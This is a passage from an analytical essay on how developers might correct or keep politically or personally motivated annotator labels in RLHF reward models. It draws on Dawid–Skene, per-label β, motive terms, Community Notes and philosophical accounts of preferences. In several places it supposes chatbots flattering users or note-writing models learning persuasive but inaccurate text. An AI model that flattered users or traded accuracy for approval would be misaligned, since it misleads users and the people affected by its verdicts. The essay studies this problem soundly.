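To see what needs correcting, take two answers about gun control that are equally good by the task's standard. A reward model should give them the same score. In this invented case, though, 70 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B choose the first answer. With β = 1, the reward model learns a gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of all labels that favour the first answer. The gap therefore depends on who is in the pool:

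| Annotators | Share choosing the first answer | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 70% group A, 30% group B | 61% | 0.45 |
| Half and half | 55% | 0.20 |
| One third group A, two thirds group B | 50% | 0 |
| Group B only | 40% | −0.41 |

With the penalty strength λ at 0.1, fine-tuning raises the odds of the first answer against the second almost 90-fold with the original pool and about 7-fold with the balanced one. Balancing reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because group A leans further from an even split than group B does. A pool with one third from group A happens to give the right result, but the developer could pick that share only if it already knew the answers were equally good.

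### Dropping or down-weighting annotators

The simplest adjustment is for the developer to give each annotator a weight and add up the weights instead of counting labels. Dropping an annotator means setting their weight to zero. If the developer drops group A, the gap changes from 0.45 to −0.41, which is nearly as large an error in the other direction. Filters that ignore group membership can also change the result a good deal. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators, the majority classification flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

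A developer can instead estimate each annotator's reliability from the labels themselves. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) describes two standard methods, both designed for classification tasks with a right answer. The Dawid–Skene method estimates how often each annotator gives each label when the true category is, for example, "toxic". Nobody knows the true categories, so the algorithm starts with a guess, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. GLAD also accounts for each item's difficulty, by setting the probability of a correct label to σ(annotator ability × item easiness), where σ is the logistic function.

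Both methods can fail badly when most annotators share a motive. Suppose every pair in a dataset is like the gun-control pair, and group A's favoured answer is listed first in half of them. With enough labels per pair, the majority vote nearly always picks group A's favourite. Group A agrees with that vote 70 per cent of the time and group B only 40 per cent, which is worse than chance. Dawid–Skene would then treat a vote from group B as weak evidence for the opposite answer, and the corrected labels would be more partisan than the originals.

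Ueda and colleagues addressed a different imbalance, the greater influence of people who label more items. They divided each label's weight by the estimated probability that its annotator would label that item. On a dataset where busy annotators tended to be less accurate, this raised the accuracy of majority voting from 76.9 to 80.9 per cent with two labels per item. In simulations, it made results worse when busy annotators were more accurate. They point out that a developer usually can't tell beforehand which case applies, because checking requires the true labels. A developer who down-weights suspected partisans has much the same difficulty knowing beforehand whether it will help.

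### Lowering β for suspect comparisons

Weights can also apply to individual comparisons, so that labels from an annotator who is partisan about guns still count fully on other topics. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) does this by setting the rationality parameter β for each comparison. When the reward model is trained, a choice with a low β counts as weak evidence of which answer is better.

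Their method starts with a language model that acts as a judge. From the prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice, the judge estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The label's β is then

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A label with D = 0.2 therefore has a β of 0.998, one with D = 0.4 has 0.5, and one with D = 0.6 has 0.002. At these settings the method is close to a filter that keeps or deletes each label. The reward model then trains on the usual loss, −ln σ(β(r_chosen − r_rejected)), with a separate β for every label.

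Horter and colleagues tested this on a dataset of about 29,000 questions that covers 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring. They turned each question into a choice between its least biased and most biased options. No people labelled these pairs. The researchers simulated the labels so that three out of four favoured the biased option, trained a reward model on them, and used it to fine-tune a small open model:

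| Model | Unbiased answers on test questions |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.4% |
| Fine-tuned with β = 1 for every label | 1.8% |
| Fine-tuned with a separate β for each label | 67.6% |

When five out of six labels favoured the biased option, the method still reached 53.5 per cent. Fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as β = 1, and so did random values. So the benefit must come from giving different labels different values of β, which works only if the judge can tell the labels apart. Compared with β = 1, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four on which the judge did little better than chance.

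Motivated labels would be much harder for a judge to recognise. The test questions have a right answer, so choosing the wrong one is evidence of a bias. But an honest annotator might choose an answer that argues for abolishing the death penalty, so that choice isn't evidence of a motive. A judge with a political slant could also mark down one side's labels more often than the other's. The developer could set β from the results of randomised tests instead, but those results describe groups of labels rather than single ones.

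Even a perfect judge would leave part of the error. Suppose 100 people label the gun-control pair, 70 from group A and 30 from group B, and both groups would split evenly if they had no motive. Motive has then moved 14 people in group A to the first answer and 3 people in group B to the second. If the developer gives those 17 labels a β close to zero, the remaining labels divide 47 to 36 and the gap is 0.27, which is larger than in the balanced pool. Part of the error remains because a low β removes the 14 people's votes for the first answer without adding the votes they would have cast for the second. The simulated experiment avoids this problem because each question has a single right answer, so the remaining labels all agree.

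A low β weakens a label only relative to other labels that bear on the same reward. As long as β is above zero, a label still pushes the reward model towards the chosen answer. A few labels with a high β can outweigh many with a low one, which is how the simulated experiment overcame a biased majority. But when every label on a pair has the same β, lowering it cannot reverse the result. It even makes the inferred gap larger, because the best-fitting gap is then

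r₁ − r₂ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / β

If 61 per cent of labels favour the first answer, the reward gap between the two answers is 0.45 at β = 1, about 0.9 at β = 0.5 and 4.5 at β = 0.1. The gap grows because, if we assume annotators choose almost at random, only a very large difference in quality could explain that much agreement. A real reward model might not reach 4.5, since it learns from many pairs at once and trains for a limited time. But a developer who lowers β for a whole topic because its labels look partisan could easily end up with stronger partisan rewards on that topic.

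### Adding a motive term to the choice model

Rather than weakening suspect labels, a developer can estimate how far motive has moved them and subtract that amount. This requires an extra term in the choice model:

P(first answer) = σ(r₁ − r₂ + c(v_g + m_g × s))

Here g is the annotator's group. The number c is 1 if the first answer favours group A's side, −1 if the second does, and 0 for a neutral pair. The stake s is 1 if the annotator believes the labels will train a public chatbot and 0 if not. The motive term m_g is the extra lean the stake produces in group g, and v_g is the group's lean without the stake. β is fixed at 1.

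The developer estimates m_g by randomly assigning the stake, as in the crossed study. Continuing the invented example, suppose the original figures of 70 and 40 per cent come from annotators who thought their labels would train a chatbot:

| | Labels train a chatbot | Labels not used | m_g, the change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 60% | 0.44 |
| Group B | 40% | 45% | −0.20 |

The last step is to set s to zero and train on the labels the model then predicts. In the pool with 70 per cent from group A, 55.5 per cent would choose the first answer, so the learned gap falls from 0.45 to 0.22. If the developer also balances the groups, the gap falls to 0.10. Unlike a low β, this adjustment can restore the votes that motive changed. It could reverse the result on a pair where both groups respond to the stake in the same direction.

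A developer could estimate m_g from a modest number of pairs and apply it to a much larger set of existing labels. This assumes that the motive is equally strong on pairs outside the experiment, but a group that leans by 0.44 on background checks may lean by twice as much on a ban. The estimate is also imprecise. With 1,500 independent labels in each condition, the 95 per cent confidence interval for group A's 0.44 runs from about 0.29 to 0.59.

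This correction also raises a problem of honesty, because the developer told half of the annotators that it would not use their labels for a chatbot and now wants to use them to correct the chatbot's reward model. It could instead tell these annotators that no individual label will train a chatbot but that average results may help to check other labels. That would be truthful, but it would give them a small stake when they were supposed to have none.

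The most serious limit is that the labels can't separate a group's lean, v_g, from a real difference in quality between the answers. Without the stake, group A's log odds are 0.41 and group B's are −0.20. These numbers fit if the answers are equally good and the groups lean by 0.41 and −0.20. They fit just as well if the first answer is better by 0.41, group A has no lean and group B leans by −0.61. The developer needs a further rule to choose between these accounts. Balancing the groups assumes that their leans cancel out. The 0.10 comes from this assumption, which is slightly wrong in this example.

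No published reward model appears to include a motive term of this kind. The closest work reduces the influence of specified features of the answers on the reward model's scores. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model so that its scores carry as much information as possible about people's preferences and as little as possible about an unwanted attribute. The paper reports that this reduced bias related to length, sycophancy and format, and improved performance on other benchmarks. A developer could treat the side an answer favours as the unwanted attribute, but this would probably remove too much. If the answers favouring one side of a question are also more accurate, the scores of a reward model that ignores the side will also reflect less of the difference in accuracy.

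### Rewarding agreement across opposed raters

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, takes a different approach to disagreement. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and an algorithm publishes those that appeal to people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the feature's original name, set out the rating model:

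predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The overall mean μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and the rater intercept i_u is how lenient this rater is. The rater factor f_u and the note factor f_n place the rater and the note on the same scale of viewpoints, so the product of the factors is positive when the viewpoints match. The note intercept i_n is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain, and the algorithm uses it as the note's score.

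The algorithm finds the values that best predict the existing ratings, with a penalty on large values that is five times heavier for intercepts than for factors. If only one side likes a note, the algorithm therefore attributes the helpful ratings to a match between the raters' viewpoint and the note's. A note gets a high intercept only if people on both sides rate it helpful. In the 2022 version, the algorithm published notes with an intercept of at least 0.40. It estimates viewpoints from the ratings alone, so a developer who copied it would not have to ask annotators about their politics.

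Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on random samples of Twitter users. In one survey, people who saw a note chosen by this type of algorithm were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. The figure was 22 per cent for notes chosen by a simple supermajority of raters. The raters were judging notes written by people, but the same model could score a language model's answers.

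For the gun-control pair, the method would do no better than balancing. If it places the two groups at equal distances on either side of zero, the part of the rating that doesn't depend on viewpoint is 55 per cent, the midpoint between 70 and 40. Community Notes can publish nothing when support is this weak, but a reward model has to score both answers, and it would still score the first higher.

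*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Community Notes ratings to train models that write notes. A reward model would predict how various types of users would rate a draft and combine the predictions into an expected note intercept, which would be the reward for fine-tuning the note writer. The paper reports no training run, so it doesn't show that the method works. Li, De and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, warn that a model trained this way could learn to write notes that are persuasive but inaccurate, or bland and inoffensive. They suggest also rewarding novelty to prevent blandness.

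Language models already write notes for X, although people still decide which ones appear, according to a summary of *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). In a field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated AI-written notes more positively than human-written ones. So a model can win approval across the political spectrum. The proposed reward would measure that approval, rather than whether the notes are accurate.

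Opposed groups can agree on a wrong answer because they both want it, and this method cannot detect a motive that nobody in the pool opposes. For instance, American annotators of both parties might prefer an answer that exaggerates their country's part in a scientific discovery. If 70 per cent of each group choose it over an equally good answer, there is no difference between the groups for the factors to explain, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.85 between answers that should score the same. People also tend to like advice that takes their side, whatever their politics.

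The other mistake is to reject a correct answer because one side dislikes it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, which describes building a note-writing bot for American elections, observes that raters may not publish a correction even if it is accurate and neutrally worded. If many members of one party believe that an election was stolen, a note contradicting that belief will have a large factor and a low intercept. A model trained on intercepts would learn to avoid the subject or write something vaguer.

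The method also depends on honest raters. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of notes whose true helpfulness they knew. With realistic numbers of ratings, the algorithm left more than 40 per cent of helpful notes unpublished even when every rater was honest. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80 per cent of those it published were unhelpful.

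To filter out unreliable raters, the algorithm drops those whose ratings often disagree with its provisional verdicts. In the simulations, this worked when few raters were dishonest. Once about 12 per cent of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they shifted the verdicts enough to escape the filter, and the algorithm published no helpful notes. Dawid–Skene has the same weakness, since it also compares raters with a consensus they helped to form. Truong and colleagues chose how the simulated raters behaved, so 12 per cent isn't necessarily the threshold for real systems.

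### What choices alone cannot settle

The difficulty with v_g is an instance of a general result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

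Behaviour alone rules out no reward function at all. Whatever R is, there is some planner that fits, because a planner can ignore R and simply produce the observed actions. The opposite wants fit too. If p and R explain what a person does, so do −R and a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever reward it has. In the choice model, changing the sign of both β and the rewards leaves every probability the same:

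σ(β(r₁ − r₂)) = σ((−β)((−r₁) − (−r₂)))

An annotator who picks the abolitionist answer may prefer it, or may dislike it and reliably choose what they dislike. Developers rule out the second possibility by assuming that β is positive. The assumption is sensible, but no number of labels could prove it.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior probably won't pick out the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest by this measure, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. A reward function and its opposite also come out about equally simple. A realistic account is probably longer because it has to spell out each bias, including why anchoring affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what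 they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this last point informally rather than proving it, and the whole result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

More data would not help either, since the result already assumes an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation. Those situations include every possible stake, so randomising the stake doesn't escape the problem. It does show how the labels change with the stake, which ordinary preference data would not. To call that change an error, the developer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what counts as rational that observation cannot supply. They point out that people constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, which suggests that people share many such assumptions.

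For some tasks, the instructions provide a standard for deciding which labels are wrong. If annotators must judge only which answer is more accurate, group A's shift of 0.44 is an error. But if they must choose the answer a public chatbot should give, the labels they give when they have a stake could be the better guide to what they want, and the same data would support a correction in the opposite direction.

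Randomised stakes also don't explain group A's remaining lean of 0.41, which could come from quality, knowledge, values or some other motive. Developers working from the same labels could therefore treat it differently, keeping it in the reward if they attribute it to quality and removing it if they attribute it to motive.

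## Whether a value learner should correct or keep motivated labels

Even a developer who knew exactly why an annotator gave a label would have to decide whether to correct it or keep it. Suppose an annotator rates the post "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference" as harmless, and says they avoid Black doctors too. Whether that label is a mistake depends on what the developer wanted to measure.

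### Three purposes of a label

A label can be evidence about the content, such as whether a quotation is genuine, or about the annotator's own preference, such as whether they like a chatty tone. It can also be a decision the annotator is entitled to make, for instance as a member of a panel that decides whether a chatbot should take sides on the death penalty.

Any effect of motive is an error when a label is used as evidence about the content being judged. If the label is evidence about a preference, the developer is trying to measure what the annotator wants, though an exaggerated label still misreports that preference. Annotators don't have to be neutral when their labels are used to make a decision, just as a vote still counts when the voter cares about the result.

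Coyne divides the annotator's role slightly differently. He treats providing evidence about facts and providing evidence about a community's preferences as two versions of one role. He adds another role, extending the developer's judgment, in which the annotator tries to answer as the developer would. Coyne also doubts that a lone annotator has any authority to decide how a system behaves. A random or representative group, which he compares to a "mini-legislature", might have some if the developer has agreed to be bound by it. So one user's thumbs-up can't determine how a chatbot should treat everybody, although users may well be entitled to decide how it talks to them.

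Developers often leave the purpose of labels unclear. In Coyne's account, the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early RLHF project, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", but they told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could read this as a request to follow company policy, community standards or their own sense of harm. The resulting labels probably mix all three, and no single rule for handling motivated labels suits such a mixture.

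### The case for correcting

A motivated label is an inaccurate measure of its target, and a model trained on it repeats the error for people who never shared the motive. If a content filter learns from annotators who think the post about Black doctors is harmless, it will leave similar posts up for every reader, including Black doctors.

In *The Market and the Forum*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1986) gives a moral reason why this matters. In a shop, we accept people's choices without asking for reasons, as long as they mainly affect the chooser. Political choices affect others, who may legitimately object to being governed by spiteful or badly formed preferences. Elster was writing about democracy, but a label that trains a public chatbot is more like a vote than a purchase because it also affects people other than the labeler.

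His argument supports correcting some labels but doesn't show who should correct them. A developer needs a standard to call a label wrong, and cannot get one from behaviour alone. If the developer takes the standard from its own staff, correction may replace the annotators' bias with the staff's.

### The case for keeping

A motive can show what people care about. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) mentions an experiment in Pakistan that offered men a bonus worth a fifth of a day's wage for anonymously ticking a box to express gratitude to the US government. A quarter of them turned the money down. Correcting for the men's feelings about the United States would remove the most informative part of their response.

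Correction also gives developers power over whose judgment counts as biased. Coyne reports that InstructGPT annotators who agreed with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time faced a "soft" rejection. That is consistent with a project that openly aims at the researchers' preferences, but the developer would mislead people by presenting the resulting labels as the public's view. Even a simple majority vote involves a moral choice. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that majority voting can under-represent some social groups, and *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) warns that reward signals may treat the majority's values as universal. Correcting labels for motive also involves a moral choice, and outsiders would find it harder to spot.

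Group differences can also reflect experience. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that when developers discard minority opinions about hate speech, they may lose the judgments of the people who know most about it. A Black doctor who has heard patients say "it's just my preference" may recognise an insult that other annotators miss, but also has something to gain if sites remove such posts. A developer who saw only the group difference and the possible motive might mistake the better-informed label for a biased one and change it. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that disagreement can be valuable on factual tasks too, so developers still need to consider minority opinions when a question has a right answer.

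But they defend disagreement only when it is relevant to the task, and they distinguish between belonging to a group and having a perspective that adds knowledge. An annotator who dislikes Black doctors disagrees with the majority, but the dislike is not evidence about whether the post insults anyone. Ghafouri and colleagues also want developers to check labels before preserving them. They would discard answers from people who have no real preference, rewrite instructions that people interpret differently, and use pluralistic methods only on genuine preferences. These checks would improve the data, but developers would still have to decide what to do about motivated preferences, because those can be genuine.

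Strategic labels are the hardest kind to justify keeping. Elster points out that when people can gain by misstating their preferences, the result can be one that everybody likes less than some alternative. Suppose equal numbers of opponents and supporters of the death penalty rank four replies, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to last place. If everyone ranks honestly, they put their own side's reply first, a balanced reply second, a refusal to answer third and the other side's reply last. For each pair of opposed annotators, the balanced reply gets 4 points, each one-sided reply 3 and the refusal 2. But if both sides move the balanced reply below the refusal, hoping to help their favourite, the refusal wins with 4 points. A developer who kept these rankings would then favour the refusal, although every annotator would rather have had the balanced reply.

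### Separating facts from wants

A middle position is to discount a motivated label as evidence about the world but keep it as evidence about what the person wants. The developer would ignore the tolerant rating when scoring the post for racism, but record that this annotator wants such posts to stay up.

The simplest way to separate annotators' judgments from their preferences is to ask two questions. Annotators could say whether the post insults people because of their race, then whether the site should remove it. For the death-penalty answers, they could say which is more accurate, then which they would like a chatbot to give. The developer would train its measure of accuracy on the first set of labels and use the second to decide how the chatbot should respond to disagreement.

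*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. A model with Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable answers, one with steerable pluralism can answer from a chosen perspective, and one with distributional pluralism gives varied answers in about the same proportions as a population would. According to the paper, developers should also state whose judgments define success, whether those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group. A record of what annotators want could help with any of these aims, but it would be a poor guide to factual questions, such as whether a quotation is real.

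An annotator with a motivated belief may sincerely judge the welcome answer more accurate, so the same slant can affect both labels even when they come from separate questions. Collecting judgments of accuracy before annotators have a reason to favour one answer could help. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment in which pairs of people read the same file about a traffic accident and bargained over a settlement, one for the plaintiff and the other for the defendant. Participants also predicted how the judge had ruled, with a reward for accuracy. The two sides' predictions differed greatly when participants knew their role before reading the file, and much less when they learned it afterwards. The experiment tested bargaining rather than AI annotation, and developers can't collect judgments early enough from annotators who already have strong views on a topic, such as the death penalty.

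Even after separation, the developer also has to decide how much weight to give what people want. For example, a record that people want flattery isn't by itself a reason to flatter them.

### The value of a comforting belief

Bénabou and Tirole treat beliefs as things people value in their own right. Hope can feel good, and confidence can help someone persevere with a difficult project. On this view, a user who rates a flattering answer highly may be reporting a real benefit, and a value learner that counted only accuracy would miss it.

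They also give strong reasons not to take the benefit at face value. In one version of their model, people know that they tend to hide bad news from themselves, and their comfort rises in proportion to their confidence. Self-deception then gives them no more comfort on average than honesty would. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel were in the right. An honest, accurate chatbot leaves 60 per cent of them certain that they were right and 40 per cent certain that they were wrong, so their average confidence in having been right is 60 per cent. If the chatbot instead approves of everyone and people know this, they learn nothing from its approval and all remain 60 per cent confident. The average is the same, but the people who were in the wrong have lost their reason to apologise. Flattery adds comfort overall only if users don't realise that everyone gets it.

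False comfort can also spread. Bénabou and Tirole argue that denial becomes contagious when each person's denial makes the situation worse for the others, because the truth is then harder to face. Two roommates could easily end up in this position if a chatbot tells each of them that the other is to blame.

### What people would want if they knew more

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. He thought morality should be concerned with true preferences. A value learner based on this view would estimate the rating the user would give after learning that neutral readers blamed them for the quarrel. Many users might then want a more critical answer.

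Nobody observes true preferences, so a developer who is confident that users would agree if they knew more could override almost any rating, and users would find it hard to prove the developer wrong. Heath (1988) makes a similar complaint in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*. He considers Harsanyi's exclusion of decisions made in haste or strong excitement internally inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. Flattery raises a more specific problem, because its comfort may depend on the user not knowing the facts. Someone who already knows they were in the wrong gains little from hearing that they were right. Asking what users would want if they knew more therefore gives almost no weight to comforting illusions, even if they do some good.

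Harsanyi would also exclude sadistic, envious, resentful and malicious preferences, even if they survive full information. He argues that our duties to other people rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. This would exclude a tolerant rating that came from hostility to Black people, but not the same rating from someone who believes that sites should remove almost nothing. The label alone doesn't show which annotator gave it.

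The list of excluded motives is also hard to apply. Someone who rejects an offer of $2 out of $10 in an ultimatum game costs the other player $8. One observer may call this resentment and another a defence of fairness. If the developer classifies the motives, it can exclude preferences it dislikes by attributing them to a motive on the list.

### Laundering preferences

The political theorist Robert Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, suggests that when preferences seem "dirty", we should see whether we can clean them before discarding them. He argues that a ranking of options leaves out much of what lies behind a person's preferences. Elster reports that Goodin defends a form of laundering in which people censor themselves. In feedback data, this would mean that the annotator, rather than the developer, decides which reactions to leave out.

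Labeling instructions could ask annotators to set aside any reaction they wouldn't be willing to defend to the person a post is about. Someone who finds the post about Black doctors harmless would have to imagine explaining this to a Black doctor. Some annotators can probably set such reactions aside, since the reminders about bias that Hube and colleagues tested reduced bias.

Elster mentions the standard objection that any institution for eliminating bad preferences would be taken over by people who want power. Self-censorship only partly answers this objection, because the developer still writes the instructions and could word them to discourage one side. It also works worst on the annotators who need it most, because a person who sincerely regards avoiding Black doctors as a matter of taste sees no reason to censor that preference.

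Elster is more interested in changing preferences through public discussion. People who argue in public can't easily say that a policy is right just because it benefits them, and he thinks they may come to care about the common good after appealing to it for long enough. Annotators who discussed difficult posts as a panel might therefore give different labels from people working alone. But Elster warns that people with time for political discussion tend to be privileged, so opening the discussion to any volunteer could make the pool of annotators less representative.

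### Applying the positions to three labels

The positions give different instructions for a tolerant rating of a racist post, a user's high rating for flattery, and the rejection of unfair offers by people who think they are training an AI:

| Label | Correct it | Keep it | Separate fact from want |
|---|---|---|---|
| A racist post rated as harmless | Remove the effect of racist attitudes from the score | Count the rating as one of the community's views | Ignore the rating when judging whether the post is racist, but record the wish to leave it up |
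| A high rating for flattery | Remove the extra approval that comes from being involved | Reward the model for giving users what they like | Don't count the rating as evidence of good advice, but record the wish for support |
| An unfair offer rejected only when training an AI | Use the choices people make in ordinary games | Train the AI on the rejections | Use ordinary choices to predict people, and the rejections as evidence of what they want from an AI |

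How to treat labels for the racist post depends largely on what annotators were asked. If they were asked about their personal perceptions, as in Sap and colleagues' study, a tolerant answer is a correct report. Coyne recommends treating offensiveness as a matter of community standards and recording the share of people who hold each view. On that approach, if 30 out of 100 representative annotators find the post harmless, the developer should record that 70 per cent find it offensive rather than record a unanimous verdict. But if the question is whether the post treats people worse because of their race, an annotator's agreement with the post is no evidence that it doesn't. People who want to keep motivated labels could consistently accept this, since Fazelpour and Fleisher defend only relevant disagreement. They would still disagree with people who want to correct the labels about whether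 an annotator's wish to leave the post up should affect what the site does.

For flattery, all three positions can agree that the user's high rating doesn't show that the user behaved well. Elster's distinction between private and public choices helps separate the answer's tone from its verdict. A warm tone mainly affects the user, so the user's taste should usually decide it. The verdict on who owes whom an apology also affects the roommate, who had no say in the rating. A developer could collect separate ratings for tone and advice, and train the model to be kind without always taking the user's side. Separating them seems clearly better than the alternatives here, provided that users can rate the two independently.

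Developers could also consider users' earlier choices. Bénabou and Tirole argue that people may benefit from protecting critics in advance, because they will want to silence those critics once there is bad news. Similarly, a chatbot could ask new users whether they want frank advice about their own behaviour, and the developer could give that answer more weight than an angry thumbs-down after a quarrel. Users might overstate their wish for frank advice a little, since most people like to think they welcome criticism.

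The choice between correcting and keeping labels from the ultimatum game depends on whether the AI has to predict people's behaviour or learn what is fair. Harsanyi's distinction between personal and moral preferences offers one reason why a player might respond differently to the same offer when training an AI. In his account, moral preferences give everyone's interests equal weight, as if the person choosing had the same chance of being anyone affected. A player could accept an offer out of personal preference but reject it out of moral preference, without either response being a distortion of the other.

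The experiments don't establish that the rejections were moral preferences of this kind, because participants didn't know what their rejections would teach the AI. The developer could use Harsanyi's test to ask more directly, by having people choose which rule the AI should follow if they had an equal chance of being on either side of the split. Any accepted split of $10 gives them $5 on average, and a rejected one gives them nothing. People who care only about their average winnings should want the AI to accept every offer, unless rejections lead to better behaviour later. Those who still choose rejection must value equality or expect rejection to discourage unfair offers, and either reason would be worth knowing before training the AI.

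### Who should decide

Coyne recommends different decision-makers for different questions. Developers can choose a chatbot's style, since they own the product and have a reputation to protect. Annotators with relevant knowledge should judge factual accuracy. For political controversies, he favours input from a representative group, even on whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a factual question, but a decision to refuse affects public debate.

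The same division could apply to the decision to call a label motivated. When a developer plants a false quotation, it can tell which labels are wrong by checking the original document. For the post about Black doctors, a representative panel could decide which reasons for tolerance are relevant. The panel should include people whom such posts target, and the developer should pay its members so that people who aren't well off can take part. The panel should choose its rule before seeing how the rule would change the scores, because otherwise it may pick the correction that gives the result it wants.

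A developer that uses a panel is still responsible for the outcome. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents annotators as independent while it keeps much of the control. A developer that overrules the panel or filters its labels shouldn't describe the outcome as the public's decision. One argument for leaving more decisions with developers is that this makes it clear who is responsible for any harm.

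### What annotators and users should know

Annotators should know what their labels are for, whether the developer may adjust them, and whether it will use information about annotators' politics or race. People who think they are voting on a chatbot's behaviour would have reason to feel deceived if the developer treated their votes as faulty measurements.

This openness has drawbacks. Telling annotators that their labels will train a chatbot gives them a stake in the outcome, and telling them exactly how a correction works helps them defeat it. If the developer halves a group's apparent lean, an annotator who wants to shift a score by 10 points can exaggerate by 20. A reasonable compromise is to tell annotators beforehand that their labels may be adjusted and to publish the formula after labelling has finished.

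Outsiders need enough information to check the correction. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls for developers to release each annotator's preferences instead of only the combined labels. This would let other researchers see whose views the correction had removed. If the risk to annotators' privacy is too great, the developer could publish group averages from before and after the correction.

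Users should know whose judgments shaped a chatbot, whether their own ratings will train it, and whether training has rewarded it for pleasing people who ask about their own conduct. In the example of the quarrels, the comfort of being told "you were right" would largely disappear once users knew that everyone hears it. A developer that defends flattery by pointing to this comfort is therefore relying on users not to know how the chatbot works.
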